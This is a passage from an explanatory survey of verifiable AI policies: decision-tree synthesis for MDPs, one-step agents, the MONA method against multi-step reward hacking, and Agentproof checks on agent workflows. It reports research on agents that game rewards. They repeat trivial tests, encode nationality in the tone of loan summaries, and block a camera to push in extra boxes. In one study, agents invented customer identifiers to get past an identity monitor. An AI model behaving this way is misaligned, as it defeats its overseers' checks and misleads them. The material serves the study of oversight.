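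The only optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth at least 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, about 4% more. It steers the robot away from a staircase-shaped passage in the upper left and acts poorly inside it. In one cell, it pushes the robot against a wall until a slip happens to move it to another cell. This adds little to the average because the robot rarely ends up there.

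Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish the mapping problem, which is to find a small tree for a given policy, from the synthesis problem, which is to find the best policy that a small tree can represent. The difference matters even when the designer requires an optimal policy, because an MDP can have many optimal policies. In some of their experiments, the optimal policy computed by the model checker Storm didn't fit into a tree of depth 5, but another optimal policy fitted into one of depth 2.

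### Why the best tree is hard to find

A computer can find the best unrestricted policy for an MDP in polynomial time, but Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that finding the best tree of a given depth is NP-hard. They start from the exact cover problem, which is to decide whether some triples from a given list together contain every one of n items exactly once.

The reduction uses an MDP with one state for each of n items, followed by three extra states. Each state has its own correct action, which leads to the next state, and every other action leads to failure. A tree can succeed reliably only if it sends each state to a separate leaf. Each test in the tree checks either whether the state's item belongs to a particular triple or whether the state is a particular one. For n above 7, a tree of depth n/3 + 2 can separate all the states exactly when an exact cover exists, because each of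 the first n/3 tests must split off three new items to leave only the three extra states for the last two tests.

When an MDP's policies are restricted to decision trees, the best policy may depend on the initial condition and even on the history, although an unrestricted MDP has an optimal policy that depends on neither. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) show this in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* for policies with a separate tree for each stage. A leaf prescribes one action for several states, so the best compromise depends on which of these states is most likely, and the initial condition and the history both affect that.

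A designer might accept these complications in hospital triage, where staff need rules that they can apply under stress and that the public can debate. Grand-Clément and colleagues built a triage model from the records of 807 COVID-19 patients. They ignored the history to keep the computation manageable, and fitted a tree at each stage, working backwards from the last. In simulations, the resulting rule reduced excess deaths by up to 25% compared with New York State's official guidelines and with a first-come-first-served rule.

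They also prove that some optimal tree policy is deterministic when each stage has its own tree. When all stages share one tree, randomising can help, as it did for the agent without memory that had to play a and then b. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore allow a leaf to prescribe a random choice. Their agent also picks at random when the leaf names an action that isn't available in the current state, so the tree doesn't need extra tests to check which actions are available.

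### Searching whole families of trees

If there are ten possible tests and four actions, there are 10³ × 4⁴ = 256,000 trees of depth 2, but about 4 × 10²⁴ of depth 4. The tool developed by Andriushchenko and colleagues, dtPaynt, avoids going through them one at a time. It starts with the family of all trees of the chosen depth and proceeds as follows:

1. Build an MDP in which the agent may take an action in a state only if at least one tree in the family takes it there. Solve this MDP.
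2. If its value is no better than that of the best tree found so far, discard the whole family.
3. Otherwise, use Z3 to determine whether some tree in the family represents the solution. If so, that tree is the best in the family, and the search of this family is over.
4. If not, Z3 identifies a small set of states where no tree in the family matches the solution. Look for two trees that differ in a single parameter and between them give the right action in each of these states. Evaluate both trees, split the family at that parameter, and repeat the procedure for each half.

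The MDP in the first step is a relaxation, because the agent can take one tree's action in one state and another tree's action in the next. Its value is therefore an upper bound for every tree in the family. Given enough time, the search finds the best tree of the chosen depth and proves it optimal. The tool tries smaller depths first, because finding a good tree early lets it discard more families later.

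Andriushchenko and colleagues tested dtPaynt on 21 models at depths 1 to 8, with a 20-minute limit for each combination of model and depth. dtPaynt usually ran out of time before finishing the search, so it returned a tree without proving that the tree was the best. OMDT, an earlier tool that encodes the whole problem as one mixed-integer program, also usually ran out of time. The two tools did about equally well on the ten smaller models, but OMDT never found a better tree than dtPaynt on the 11 larger ones.

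The main obstacle is tree depth. For several models, a near-optimal tree needs more than eight levels, and dtPaynt couldn't find one. Its best tree for a large maze scored 0.76, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1. The number of states matters less. For a protocol with a million states, dtPaynt found an optimal tree with a single leaf in nine minutes.

Another tool, dtControl, solves the mapping problem. It took less than two seconds on each of the 21 models, but its trees can be much larger because it doesn't consider alternative policies. For a consensus protocol, dtPaynt's tree scored 0.93 on the same scale with ten inner nodes, while dtControl's tree had 38 times as many.

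The two tools can also work together. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a tree that dtControl had built for a model with 1.5 million states and used dtPaynt to replace its subtrees with smaller ones. This reduced the tree from 236 inner nodes to 22 in half an hour and lowered its score by only 1%. A later tool, dtNESt, automates this approach. It builds a tree with dtControl2, shrinks its subtrees with dtPaynt and passes the result back to both tools for further improvement.

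### Leaving out decisions that don't matter

A tree can also be smaller if it doesn't have to specify an action for every state. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that leaves out decisions with little or no effect on the result. The user sets an allowed error ε, and the tool returns a tree whose value from the initial state is within ε of the optimum.

Their example is a robot on a hillside that must reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle. Each move has a 10% chance of making it slide south. The earlier tool, dtControl2, represents Storm's optimal policy with 33 nodes. A robot that acts optimally never enters the column x = 0, for instance, so the new tool doesn't need to cover that column in its tree. Removing such decisions reduces the tree to 21 nodes without lowering the probability of success. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough. The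 robot goes up to the top edge, then right until it reaches the edge, then down. This route is slightly riskier than the optimal policy because the robot may slide into an obstacle on the way up.

The tool first uses Storm to solve the MDP. It then collects the acceptable actions for each state, because a tree is easier to fit if it can choose among several. Accepting every action with the optimal value could keep the agent from ever reaching the goal. Suppose two rooms each have an exit and a door to the other room. Both actions in each room have value 1, since the agent can still leave afterwards, but an agent that always uses the connecting door never gets out. The tool therefore accepts an action only if it is optimal and has some chance of bringing the agent closer to the goal. It also accepts a uniformly random choice where all actions have the same value, since the agent then gets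 out eventually.

Next, Kinská and colleagues remove four kinds of states from the examples:

- States where every action is acceptable.
- States that the agent never reaches from the initial state if it takes only acceptable actions.
- States from which the agent always arrives at the same later state, whatever it does.
- States where the gap between the best and the worst possible probability of success is at most ε.

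Only the last kind of state can lower the value, and they prove that the total loss is at most ε however many such states there are. The gap at a state covers everything that can happen from then on, so the agent can lose at most ε in total from the first such state it reaches, even if it passes through others later.

The tool then fits a tree to the remaining states, splitting on single features and on conditions taken from the model's description. It can weight the states by importance in four ways, one of which is essentially VIPER's w(s) with the optimal values in place of the teacher's. It can also stop splitting when most of the states at a node have the same action, and choose the action by a weighted vote.

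The tool then prunes the tree. For every inner node with two leaves below it, the tool tries replacing the node with a single leaf and uses Storm to compute the value of the new tree. It keeps the replacement that increases the loss least and repeats this until any further cut would raise the loss above ε. Pruning requires so many calls to Storm that the tool attempts it only for trees with fewer than 50 nodes.

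Early stopping can make the loss larger than ε, so Storm checks the tree before the tool returns it. This check means the designer doesn't have to trust the shortcuts. If the tree fails, the tool fits a new one with a stricter stopping rule. After at most six attempts, the tool no longer stops early, and the tree reproduces an acceptable action in every remaining state.

### How the tools compare

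Kinská and colleagues compared the new tool with dtControl2, dtPaynt and dtNESt on 38 models, most of which had between 40,000 and 500,000 states. They ran the new tool in 12 configurations and kept the smallest tree. This tree was always smaller than the one from dtControl2, and more than 100 times smaller for 12 models. dtPaynt solved only 15 of the models, and its tree was larger than the new tool's for nine of them. Where dtNESt also produced a tree, the new tool's tree was never larger. It was at most half the size for 23 models and more than ten times smaller for ten.

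This comparison favours the new tool, because only the new tool had 12 attempts. It was also allowed some error, while dtNESt ran with ε = 0 because dtNESt mostly crashed otherwise. In a fairer test, three configurations of the new tool shared a 20-minute limit, the same limit dtNESt had. The new tool still produced the smaller tree in all but a few cases.

At ε = 0.01, 30 of the 38 trees had at most 15 nodes, compared with 28 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 15 at ε = 0. Some of the difference between 28 and 15 may come from runs that the tool aborted at ε = 0. In these cases, a second check showed that the policy Storm had returned as optimal wasn't exactly optimal.

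The next table shows the number of nodes for three of the models. Kinská and colleagues do not give this number for dtNESt when they discuss the first model.

| Model | dtControl2 | dtNESt | dtControl2+ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five processes competing for a resource | 171,373 | – | 1 |
| Two stations sharing a communication line | 125 | 25 | 5 at ε = 10⁻⁶, 3 at ε = 0.01 |
| Ten processes passing tokens | 1,317 | 719 | No decisions left to represent |

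The largest reductions come from models in which there was little to decide. In the token model, the system reaches its goal with probability 1 whatever the agent does, so the 1,317 nodes described arbitrary choices. At ε = 0.01, a single node was enough for 18 of the 38 models. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already reported single-leaf optimal trees for the first model and for a larger version of the token model, although Kinská and colleagues call this previously unobserved. The communication line is a better test of the method, because the order in which stations send affects the delivery time. Its policy has only five nodes, so an engineer can read all of it. If the first station is ready or transmitting, it should finish unless there has been a collision, and otherwise the second station should go ahead.

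### Close to a teacher or close to the optimum

A tree copied from a teacher can fall short of the optimum for two reasons. If V is the optimal value from the initial state, then

V − V(tree) = (V − V(teacher)) + (V(teacher) − V(tree)).

The theorem behind VIPER limits how far the tree falls short of the network, but not how far the network falls short of the best possible policy. If a network reaches its goal 80% of the time when 95% is possible, a perfect copy also falls 15 percentage points short, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal it. In Atari Pong, the network already had the maximum score, so it had no shortfall, but a designer usually doesn't know the best possible result. The check in dtControl2+ε limits the total shortfall, but it needs a model that Storm can solve, whereas copying needs only a teacher and a simulator.

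Both guarantees are averages over runs that start from the initial state, so they allow a tree to do badly in states that it rarely reaches. Suppose the tree reaches state s with probability p. An agent could follow the tree until it gets to s and act optimally from then on. It would gain p × (V(s) − V(tree, s)) over the tree, where V(tree, s) is the tree's value from s. Since it can't do better than the optimal policy, a tree within ε of the optimum satisfies

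V(s) − V(tree, s) ≤ ε/p.

With ε = 0.001, a state that the tree reaches one time in ten has a loss of at most 0.01. For a state that it reaches one time in a thousand, the limit is 1, so the tree could fail every time from that state even if the optimal policy always succeeds.

The guarantee doesn't cover states that the tree never reaches. The hillside robot's 21-node tree loses nothing compared with the 33-node tree as long as the robot starts where the model assumes. If someone puts it down in the column x = 0, the smaller tree still gives an action, but the tool never checked whether that action makes sense there. A designer who expects other starting points can add a random choice among them to the model. With 100 equally likely starting points, p is at least 0.01 for each of them, so keeping every loss below 0.001 requires ε = 0.00001. The tree will probably need more nodes.

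Errors in the model's probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose the five-node tree fails only if the robot slides three times in a row, and a larger tree avoids that risk. At the model's 10% chance of sliding, the five-node tree loses 0.1³ = 0.001, which is just within the allowed error. If the slope is wet and the real chance is 20%, it loses 0.008, eight times the allowed error. Pruning is particularly sensitive to such errors because it removes precautions against events that have a low probability in the model.

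The proof for toy Pong doesn't have the first of these weaknesses. It uses no probabilities and covers every start in the upper half of the screen, so a rare start counts as much as a common one. An average over many games could easily have missed the failure near the edge. But the proof also depends on its model, which assumes the ball moves without friction and bounces without losing speed.

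## Agents trained to look one step ahead

A decision tree makes a policy short, but a reviewer may still have to trace an action's effects over many later steps to see why it is good. A designer can avoid this by having the agent consider only the immediate step. One way is to score every available action and have the agent take the one with the highest score. Another is to reward each action during training as soon as the agent takes it, regardless of what happens later. Either way, the reviewer can judge one action at a time without checking a complete plan.

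### No limit on the loss

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while another gives nothing now and a reward of M, greater than 1, at the next step. An agent that maximises its immediate reward takes the first action and gets 1. The best policy gets M, which is M times as much. For affine policies, the largest possible factor grew with the number of constraints, but here it has no limit, even with two actions and two steps.

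Like a one-step agent, the retailer who solves her ordering problem again in every period commits to only one decision at a time. But her linear program covers all the remaining periods, while the agent considers only the next reward.

An agent that adds up the next two rewards gets this example right, but it can fail if M arrives one step later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove a general version of this. Suppose a task has H steps, no single reward exceeds R, and the agent adds up the next k rewards and ignores the rest. In some tasks, it then falls short of the optimum by at least

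R × (H − 1)/(k + 1), with the fraction rounded down.

The proof uses a sequence of choices that each give a reward of R after k + 1 steps, one step too late for the agent to count it. With H = 31 and k = 2, the best policy collects ten of these rewards, while the agent may collect none.

### Step-by-step reasoning as a one-step policy

Wang and colleagues focus mainly on language-model agents that reason about the next action, take it, look at the result and start again. They model such an agent as a one-step policy with a score û(s, a), which measures how promising action a looks in state s.

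If the score ranks a above b in some state, we can build a task in which neither action gives an immediate reward, a leads to a dead end, and b leads to a state where the next action gives a reward of M. The agent chooses a and gets nothing. A common remedy is beam search, which keeps the B partial plans with the highest total scores instead of just one. It fails in a task with one good first action and B + 1 others that score higher but lead to no reward, because it drops the good action at the first step and can't return to it. An agent that simulates each action and the step after it would find the reward in both tasks.

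These proofs pair a score with a task in which it is misleading, so they don't show that step-by-step reasoning fails on any particular task. If û(s, a) equalled the immediate reward plus the most reward the agent could get afterwards, taking the highest-scoring action would be optimal. A language model that reasons about consequences before it answers may produce scores that are better than the misleading ones but worse than this ideal, so only experiments can show how well it does.

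### Finding answers in a graph

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues had agents answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts. Its nodes are people, places and other things, and its links are relations such as "was born in". Each agent started at something named in the question and followed one link at a time. The agent always had a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure. The researchers tested four language models from 2024 in two existing agent frameworks and changed only the rule for choosing links.

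The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three standard sets of questions, averaged over the eight combinations of model and framework. It also shows how often the agent's first move was a trap. A trap is a high-scoring move that makes the answer unreachable or much further away when a better move is available. The last column shows how often the agent still reached the answer after its first mistake.

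| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | First move is a trap | Recovers from first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search, eight plans | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead, two steps | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Wang and colleagues also forced the first move. The methods performed equally well when that move was correct, and all of them failed when it was a trap. This is good evidence that early choices cause much of the difference between the methods.

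However, the trap figures can't explain the accuracy figures in detail. On WebQSP, the one-step agent's first move was a trap 51.8% of the time, and it recovered from 6.1% of its mistakes. If both figures applied to the whole question set, its accuracy could be at most 51.4%, but every combination of model and framework scored at least 73.8%. The trap figures may come from a harder selection of questions, or the models may sometimes have answered from memory.

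### What FLARE changes

FLARE is Wang and colleagues' own method. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Before each action, FLARE does the following:

1. It asks a language model for up to eight candidate actions in each new state it explores.
2. It runs 16 simulations of up to three steps. In each state it has already explored, it follows the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + 1.4√(log N(s)/(N(s, a) + 1)). Here Q is the average score of earlier simulations that used the action, and N counts visits. The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried.
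3. A language model scores each simulated future as a whole, and this score enters the average of every action along the way.
4. The agent takes the first action with the highest average, then plans again from the new state.

The third step lets a bad outcome lower the value of the early action that led to it. Beam search never does this, because it only adds up scores it computed before reaching the outcome.

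In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent that reasoned one step at a time succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and the same agent with FLARE succeeded in 77.8%. An agent trained on long-run rewards with reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without tree search. With 200 tasks, the gap between 77.4% and 77.8% is less than one task, so the experiment doesn't show that planning during the task works better than training on long-run rewards.

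FLARE's choices are harder to review than those made by the one-step rule. To see why the agent chose an action, a reviewer has to read up to 16 simulated futures and decide whether the scores make sense. The method also needs a way to simulate actions, and the main experiments used tasks in which every action has a single, known result. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent that plans better may also become better at exploiting mistakes in the evaluator.

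### Adding an overseer's foresight

An agent can also exploit such mistakes during training. Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent to maximise the sum of its rewards over a whole run. If the rewards don't quite match what the designer wants, the agent may learn to earn them through behaviour the designer would reject, which is called reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one and neither is enough alone. These are hard to spot because each action can look harmless.

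MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state s, ordinary training teaches the agent to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected total of all later rewards.

MONA replaces this with

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, another model or a hand-written formula, but the estimate must not depend on what happens after the action. The agent can therefore learn to work towards distant goals, but only through actions whose usefulness the overseer can predict.

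How much reward the agent loses depends on the overseer's foresight. In the example with two actions, an overseer who knows that the second action leads to a reward of M gives that action an approval of M, and the agent takes it. If she thinks the second action is worth less than 1, the agent takes the first, and the ratio is again M.

More generally, suppose the approval is always within ε of the most the agent could earn after the action. The overseer may overrate the chosen action by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so each choice loses at most 2ε. As in the analysis of VIPER, these losses add up to the total shortfall, which is therefore at most 2εT over T steps. With 50 steps and errors of up to 0.01, the shortfall is at most 1.

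Farquhar and colleagues prove the case without errors, in which the agent is optimal. They also show that if the approval equals what an expert would earn by finishing the task herself, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's co-authors, in an interview whether the method could lead to AI that is smarter than humans. In principle it could, because judging a plan is usually easier than making one. But Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent would learn anything like move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. That move looked like a blunder to top players until after the game, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

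### Three experiments

In each experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA, but only ordinary training also credited each action with the rewards that came later.

In the first task, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that should pass them. Another model rewards the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The reward for the code depends on how many of the agent's own tests it passes, with a small penalty for length.

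In the second task, the model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects the application after reading only the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision always matches the applicant's nationality but matches the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

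The third task takes place on a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, minus a small penalty per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
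| Tests and code | Repeats one trivial test ten times and writes code that passes it. High reward, but poor results on separate tests | Writes more varied tests. Lower reward, but better results on separate tests |
| Loan applications | Conveys nationality through the tone of the summary. Average reward above 0.4 | Nationality has no effect on the decision. Average reward about 0.4 |
| Boxes and camera | Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | Pushes in one box |

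For one problem that asked for a sorted list, the ordinary agent tested its code only on an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. In the loan task, its summary for an English applicant sounded more doubtful than the one for a Welsh applicant with the same finances. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

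Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the loan hack was really a multi-step strategy, since a gloomy summary might lead any reader to reject the application. They gave the summaries to a separate model that had not been trained on the task. Early in training, that model did almost as well as the ordinary agent, so the hack needed little coordination at that stage. Later, the ordinary agent did much better, which suggests that it had learned to write and read its own signals.

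The loan experiment provides little evidence about the value of approval. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. Removing the summary's credit for the later decision prevented the hack. The programming experiment is somewhat artificial too, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer. It was already good at such problems, and they wanted to leave room for improvement.

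Only the grid experiment varied the quality of the overseer's foresight. The researchers computed the approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended, then added random errors. With larger errors, the agent had to look more steps ahead to do well, though at some horizons it still did well without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very inaccurate approval.

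### What the restriction prevents

In the grid, the agent that blocks the camera gets twice the specified reward of the MONA agent, ignoring the step penalty. But the designer actually values the first box at 1 and the second at −1, so the hack is worth 0 to the designer and the MONA agent's behaviour is worth 1. A lower specified reward can therefore mean a better outcome for the designer. The overseer has to judge actions by the future she wants, because an overseer who perfectly predicted the specified reward and judged by that would approve of blocking the camera, which leads to a second box.

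MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack whose reward comes later and which the overseer didn't foresee. This works even if she doesn't recognise the hack, as long as she sees no reason to approve its first step. In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues also started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained the agent out of it. The method can therefore remove a learned hack as well as keep the agent from discovering one.

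Training an agent to look one step ahead doesn't prevent a hack that fits into a single step. In a programming task, the agent could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It could also learn to describe its actions in a way that misleads the overseer, because approval is part of its immediate reward. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this to become a strong constraint for agents far more capable than humans.

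An agent can also take the first step of a longer hack if that step happens to pay off immediately. Farquhar and colleagues found no general theorem that rules this out. Looking further ahead doesn't even always earn more. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

MONA restricts only the training objective, so the trained network can still implement any policy. A language model may have learned to pursue long-term goals before this training, or it may work out a plan while it acts. Richard Ngo raised the second possibility in 2020 as an argument against short-sighted training, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would add. The designer can inspect the rewards and approvals, but this is a weaker check than verifying a decision tree, where a program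 can examine the policy itself.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, also rewards single responses that people rate highly. MONA is close to this method when the agent looks only one step ahead and the reward is mostly approval. But MONA can also use rewards from the environment, and a designer can let the agent optimise over several steps before approval replaces the remaining rewards. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more ways to hack the reward.

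The approval itself can reintroduce reward hacking. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a model with fixed weights, let it make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent quickly learned to influence that model through the tone of the summary, so nationality affected the decisions again. Looking only one step ahead didn't prevent this, because the approval already included the result of the second step.

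Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of possible approvals. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help her complete the task herself. This rules out any strategy she couldn't carry out. She can allow more by asking whether the action would be useful to the agent, again without seeing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this less strict approval to be the right choice in many cases.

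The overseer could also ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but its traders might notice that a summary hides the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. She would then approve the hack without knowing it. At the extreme, she lets the agent finish the task and uses the final reward as the approval, which is the same as ordinary training.

Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to find where on this range safety and performance are best balanced. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes up the question by reproducing the grid experiment and extending it to include learned approval. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommend monitoring for reward hacking first, rather than using MONA. They advise developers to consider MONA where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developers don't trust the monitor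 to catch them all.

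## Language-model agents confined to a fixed workflow

MONA restricts an agent only during training. A designer can instead restrict the running agent by putting it inside a workflow, a program that fixes in advance which steps can follow each step. The program calls the language model only inside those steps, so a checker can search the workflow for forbidden sequences of steps before it runs.

### Too many runs to check

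A free-running agent chooses every action itself. It reads the task, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment service, reads the result and continues until it decides to stop. The language model writes each call in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. A call of ten tokens can therefore take up to 10⁵⁰ forms. Even if we record only which of 20 tools the agent calls, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 calls.

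*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while software engineering tasks can take more than 100 and research tasks more than 500. Unlike a finite-state controller, a language model can base its next action on every token in the conversation so far, so its policy has no comparably short description. Tests don't replace verification, because they cover only the runs that occur during testing.

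### Turning a workflow into a graph

LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK are frameworks for writing agent workflows. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that converts a workflow from any of the four into a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call, a human decision or a router that chooses the next step. Each edge is a permitted transition from one step to another. The graph has one entry and usually one or more exits, and each tool node lists the tools it uses.

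The graph leaves out everything the model writes, so the checker assumes that the agent could take any edge out of a router. The graph therefore contains every route the agent can take, and possibly some that it never takes in practice. These extra routes can cause false alarms but can't hide a violation.

Agentproof makes six basic checks:

- The agent can reach every exit from the entry.
- From every node that the agent can reach, it can also reach an exit.
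- Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge.
- Every edge out of a router has the label "conditional".
- The graph contains a human decision, if the designer requires one.
- Every tool node names its tools.

The second check finds loops with no way out. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave a loop that has one.

### A payment that needs approval

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices, and the company wants a manager to approve every payment. The workflow permits these transitions:

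- start → read invoice
- read invoice → sort
- sort → approve, pay or end
- approve → pay or end
- pay → correct details or end
- correct details → pay

A model reads the invoice, and a router sends it to the manager. The edge from "sort" to "pay" is left over from an earlier version, in which the agent paid small invoices without asking. If a payment fails, a model corrects the bank details and the agent tries again.

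This workflow passes all six basic checks, because it does contain a human decision. Agentproof also has an optional, stricter check that removes every human node from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches a payment, some route avoids the manager. Here the checker would report

start → read invoice → sort → pay.

If the designer deletes the edge from "sort" to "pay", the search no longer finds a payment, so every route to "pay" now goes through "approve". But the workflow still permits

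start → read invoice → sort → approve → pay → correct details → pay.

The manager has approved the original payment but not the one with new bank details. The stricter check accepts this route because a human decision comes before both payments.

A rule about the order of events can catch the problem. The designer writes "after a payment, an approval must come before the next payment", and Agentproof turns this into an automaton with three states: idle, waiting and violated. A payment moves the automaton from idle to waiting, and an approval moves it back. A second payment while it is waiting moves it to violated.

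The checker then searches all reachable pairs of a node and an automaton state, much as a model checker pairs the states of a POMDP with a controller's memory states. Seven nodes and three automaton states give at most 21 pairs, even though the loop allows runs of any length. The search finds the route with the second payment. Sending the corrected details back to the manager removes that route.

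The designer needs both checks. The stricter human check ensures that an approval comes before the first payment, and the rule ensures that another comes between any two payments. The rule alone would accept a workflow with one payment and no approval, because the automaton reaches "violated" only at the second payment. An example policy in the Agentproof paper that requires approval for software deployments has the same form and gap. The rule language can't directly express "no payment until approval", because it allows "not" only in rules that forbid an event altogether.

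### Eighteen small workflows and some large random graphs

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects. Of these, two contained dead ends, one had no route to its exit, one had wrongly labelled router edges, and one had a tool node with no declared tools. Ten of the 18 had no human decision, although some of these arguably didn't need one. The researchers had included typical defects on purpose, so these numbers don't show how common such defects are in real workflows.

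The researchers also wrote 15 rules about the order of events. The search over pairs found one violation that ten random runs of the same workflow had missed: an email draft with no human review after it. The tool's rule language could express all 15 rules, but the same team had designed both the language and the rules.

To measure speed, they generated larger graphs at random. The basic checks took 4 milliseconds on a graph with 1,000 nodes and about 105 milliseconds on one with 5,000 nodes and 10,713 edges. These times exclude the search over pairs, which never covered more than 24 pairs in the experiments. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on speed and defects as very low because it comes from a single study of 18 workflows.

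The result of a check also depends on whether the graph matches the workflow. In 27 test cases, the tool extracted all the nodes and edges correctly, but it sometimes got a node's type wrong. In LangGraph workflows, it recognises human decisions by looking for "human" in the node's name, so it would treat a manager's decision called "approve" as a model call and raise a false alarm. More dangerously, it would treat a model call named "humanise_reply" as a human decision, and the checker could then accept a route that no person had approved.

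### What the model writes inside a node

Even with a correct graph, the proof covers only the order of the steps. The model might read $1,000 as $10,000 or copy a bank account number from a fraudulent email, and the manager might not notice. The proof also doesn't establish that the manager approved the payment, unless the workflow's code sends refusals to "end". If another node can run arbitrary code, the agent might make a payment there without visiting "pay". If the agent can change its workflow while running, the proof no longer applies until someone checks the new graph.

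Xavier and colleagues rely on filters to check the content of model outputs during the run. Such filters can stop harmful actions, but the agent may still fail to complete its task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked them, they often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. No other study has replicated these figures.

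A workflow that always checks identity before opening an account has the same weakness if the model supplies the identifier. The survey suggests comparing each identifier with a list of real ones. Similarly, ordinary code in the payment workflow could compare the amount and account number with those the manager approved. The model could still get either one wrong, but the payment wouldn't go through.

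### Checking only the critical segments

Many tasks don't fit a graph that a designer can draw in advance. For these, Dantas and colleagues propose verifying only the segments where a mistake would be serious, such as logging in, deleting files or moving money, and letting the agent plan freely in between. To connect the segments, the designer gives each one a contract specifying what must be true when it starts and what is guaranteed to be true when it ends.

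Suppose the agent researches a supplier, asks a manager for approval, and then pays. The approval is stored in a record, and the run ends if the record is empty after the manager decides.

| Segment | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The record is empty | The record is still empty, and the agent has paid nothing |
| Approval | The record is empty | The record is empty or holds the amount and account that the manager approved |
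| Payment | The record holds an amount and an account | The agent makes at most one payment, exactly as recorded, and the record is empty again |

Each segment guarantees what the next one assumes, so the agent can't pay without approval. The research segment may last hundreds of actions, but nobody has to examine them all. The designer can enforce that segment's contract by giving the agent no access to the payment tool or the record while the segment runs.

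Contracts also reduce the amount of checking. If a plan has ten segments with 1,000 possible routes each, it has 10³⁰ complete routes. With contracts, the checker needs to examine only 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 single-segment routes.

These are mostly proposals. According to the survey, no one has studied how to find the critical segments automatically, and combining contracts for segments that the agent creates during a run is an open problem. The survey cites Agentproof as a demonstration of segment-level verification, but the Agentproof paper describes checks only on whole graphs. Another proposal is to verify a plan template that has blanks for details such as names and amounts, and then check only that each new plan fits the template.

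### Small error rates over many steps

A workflow can have a safe order of steps and still rarely finish its task. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) analyses this problem for robots controlled by a model that takes camera images and a written instruction. Suppose that in every state, the chance that the next action is physically valid and leaves the goal within reach is at most γ. The robot then completes a task of T steps with probability at most γᵀ. For γ = 0.99 and T = 100, this limit is about 0.37.

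The 1% failure rate in this example counts only invalid actions and mistakes from which the robot can't recover in the steps it has left. An agent that often makes mistakes but can correct them may do much better than you'd expect from its raw error rate. A fixed workflow can also help by replacing model calls with ordinary code. If the code never fails and only ten of the 100 steps use a model, the limit rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

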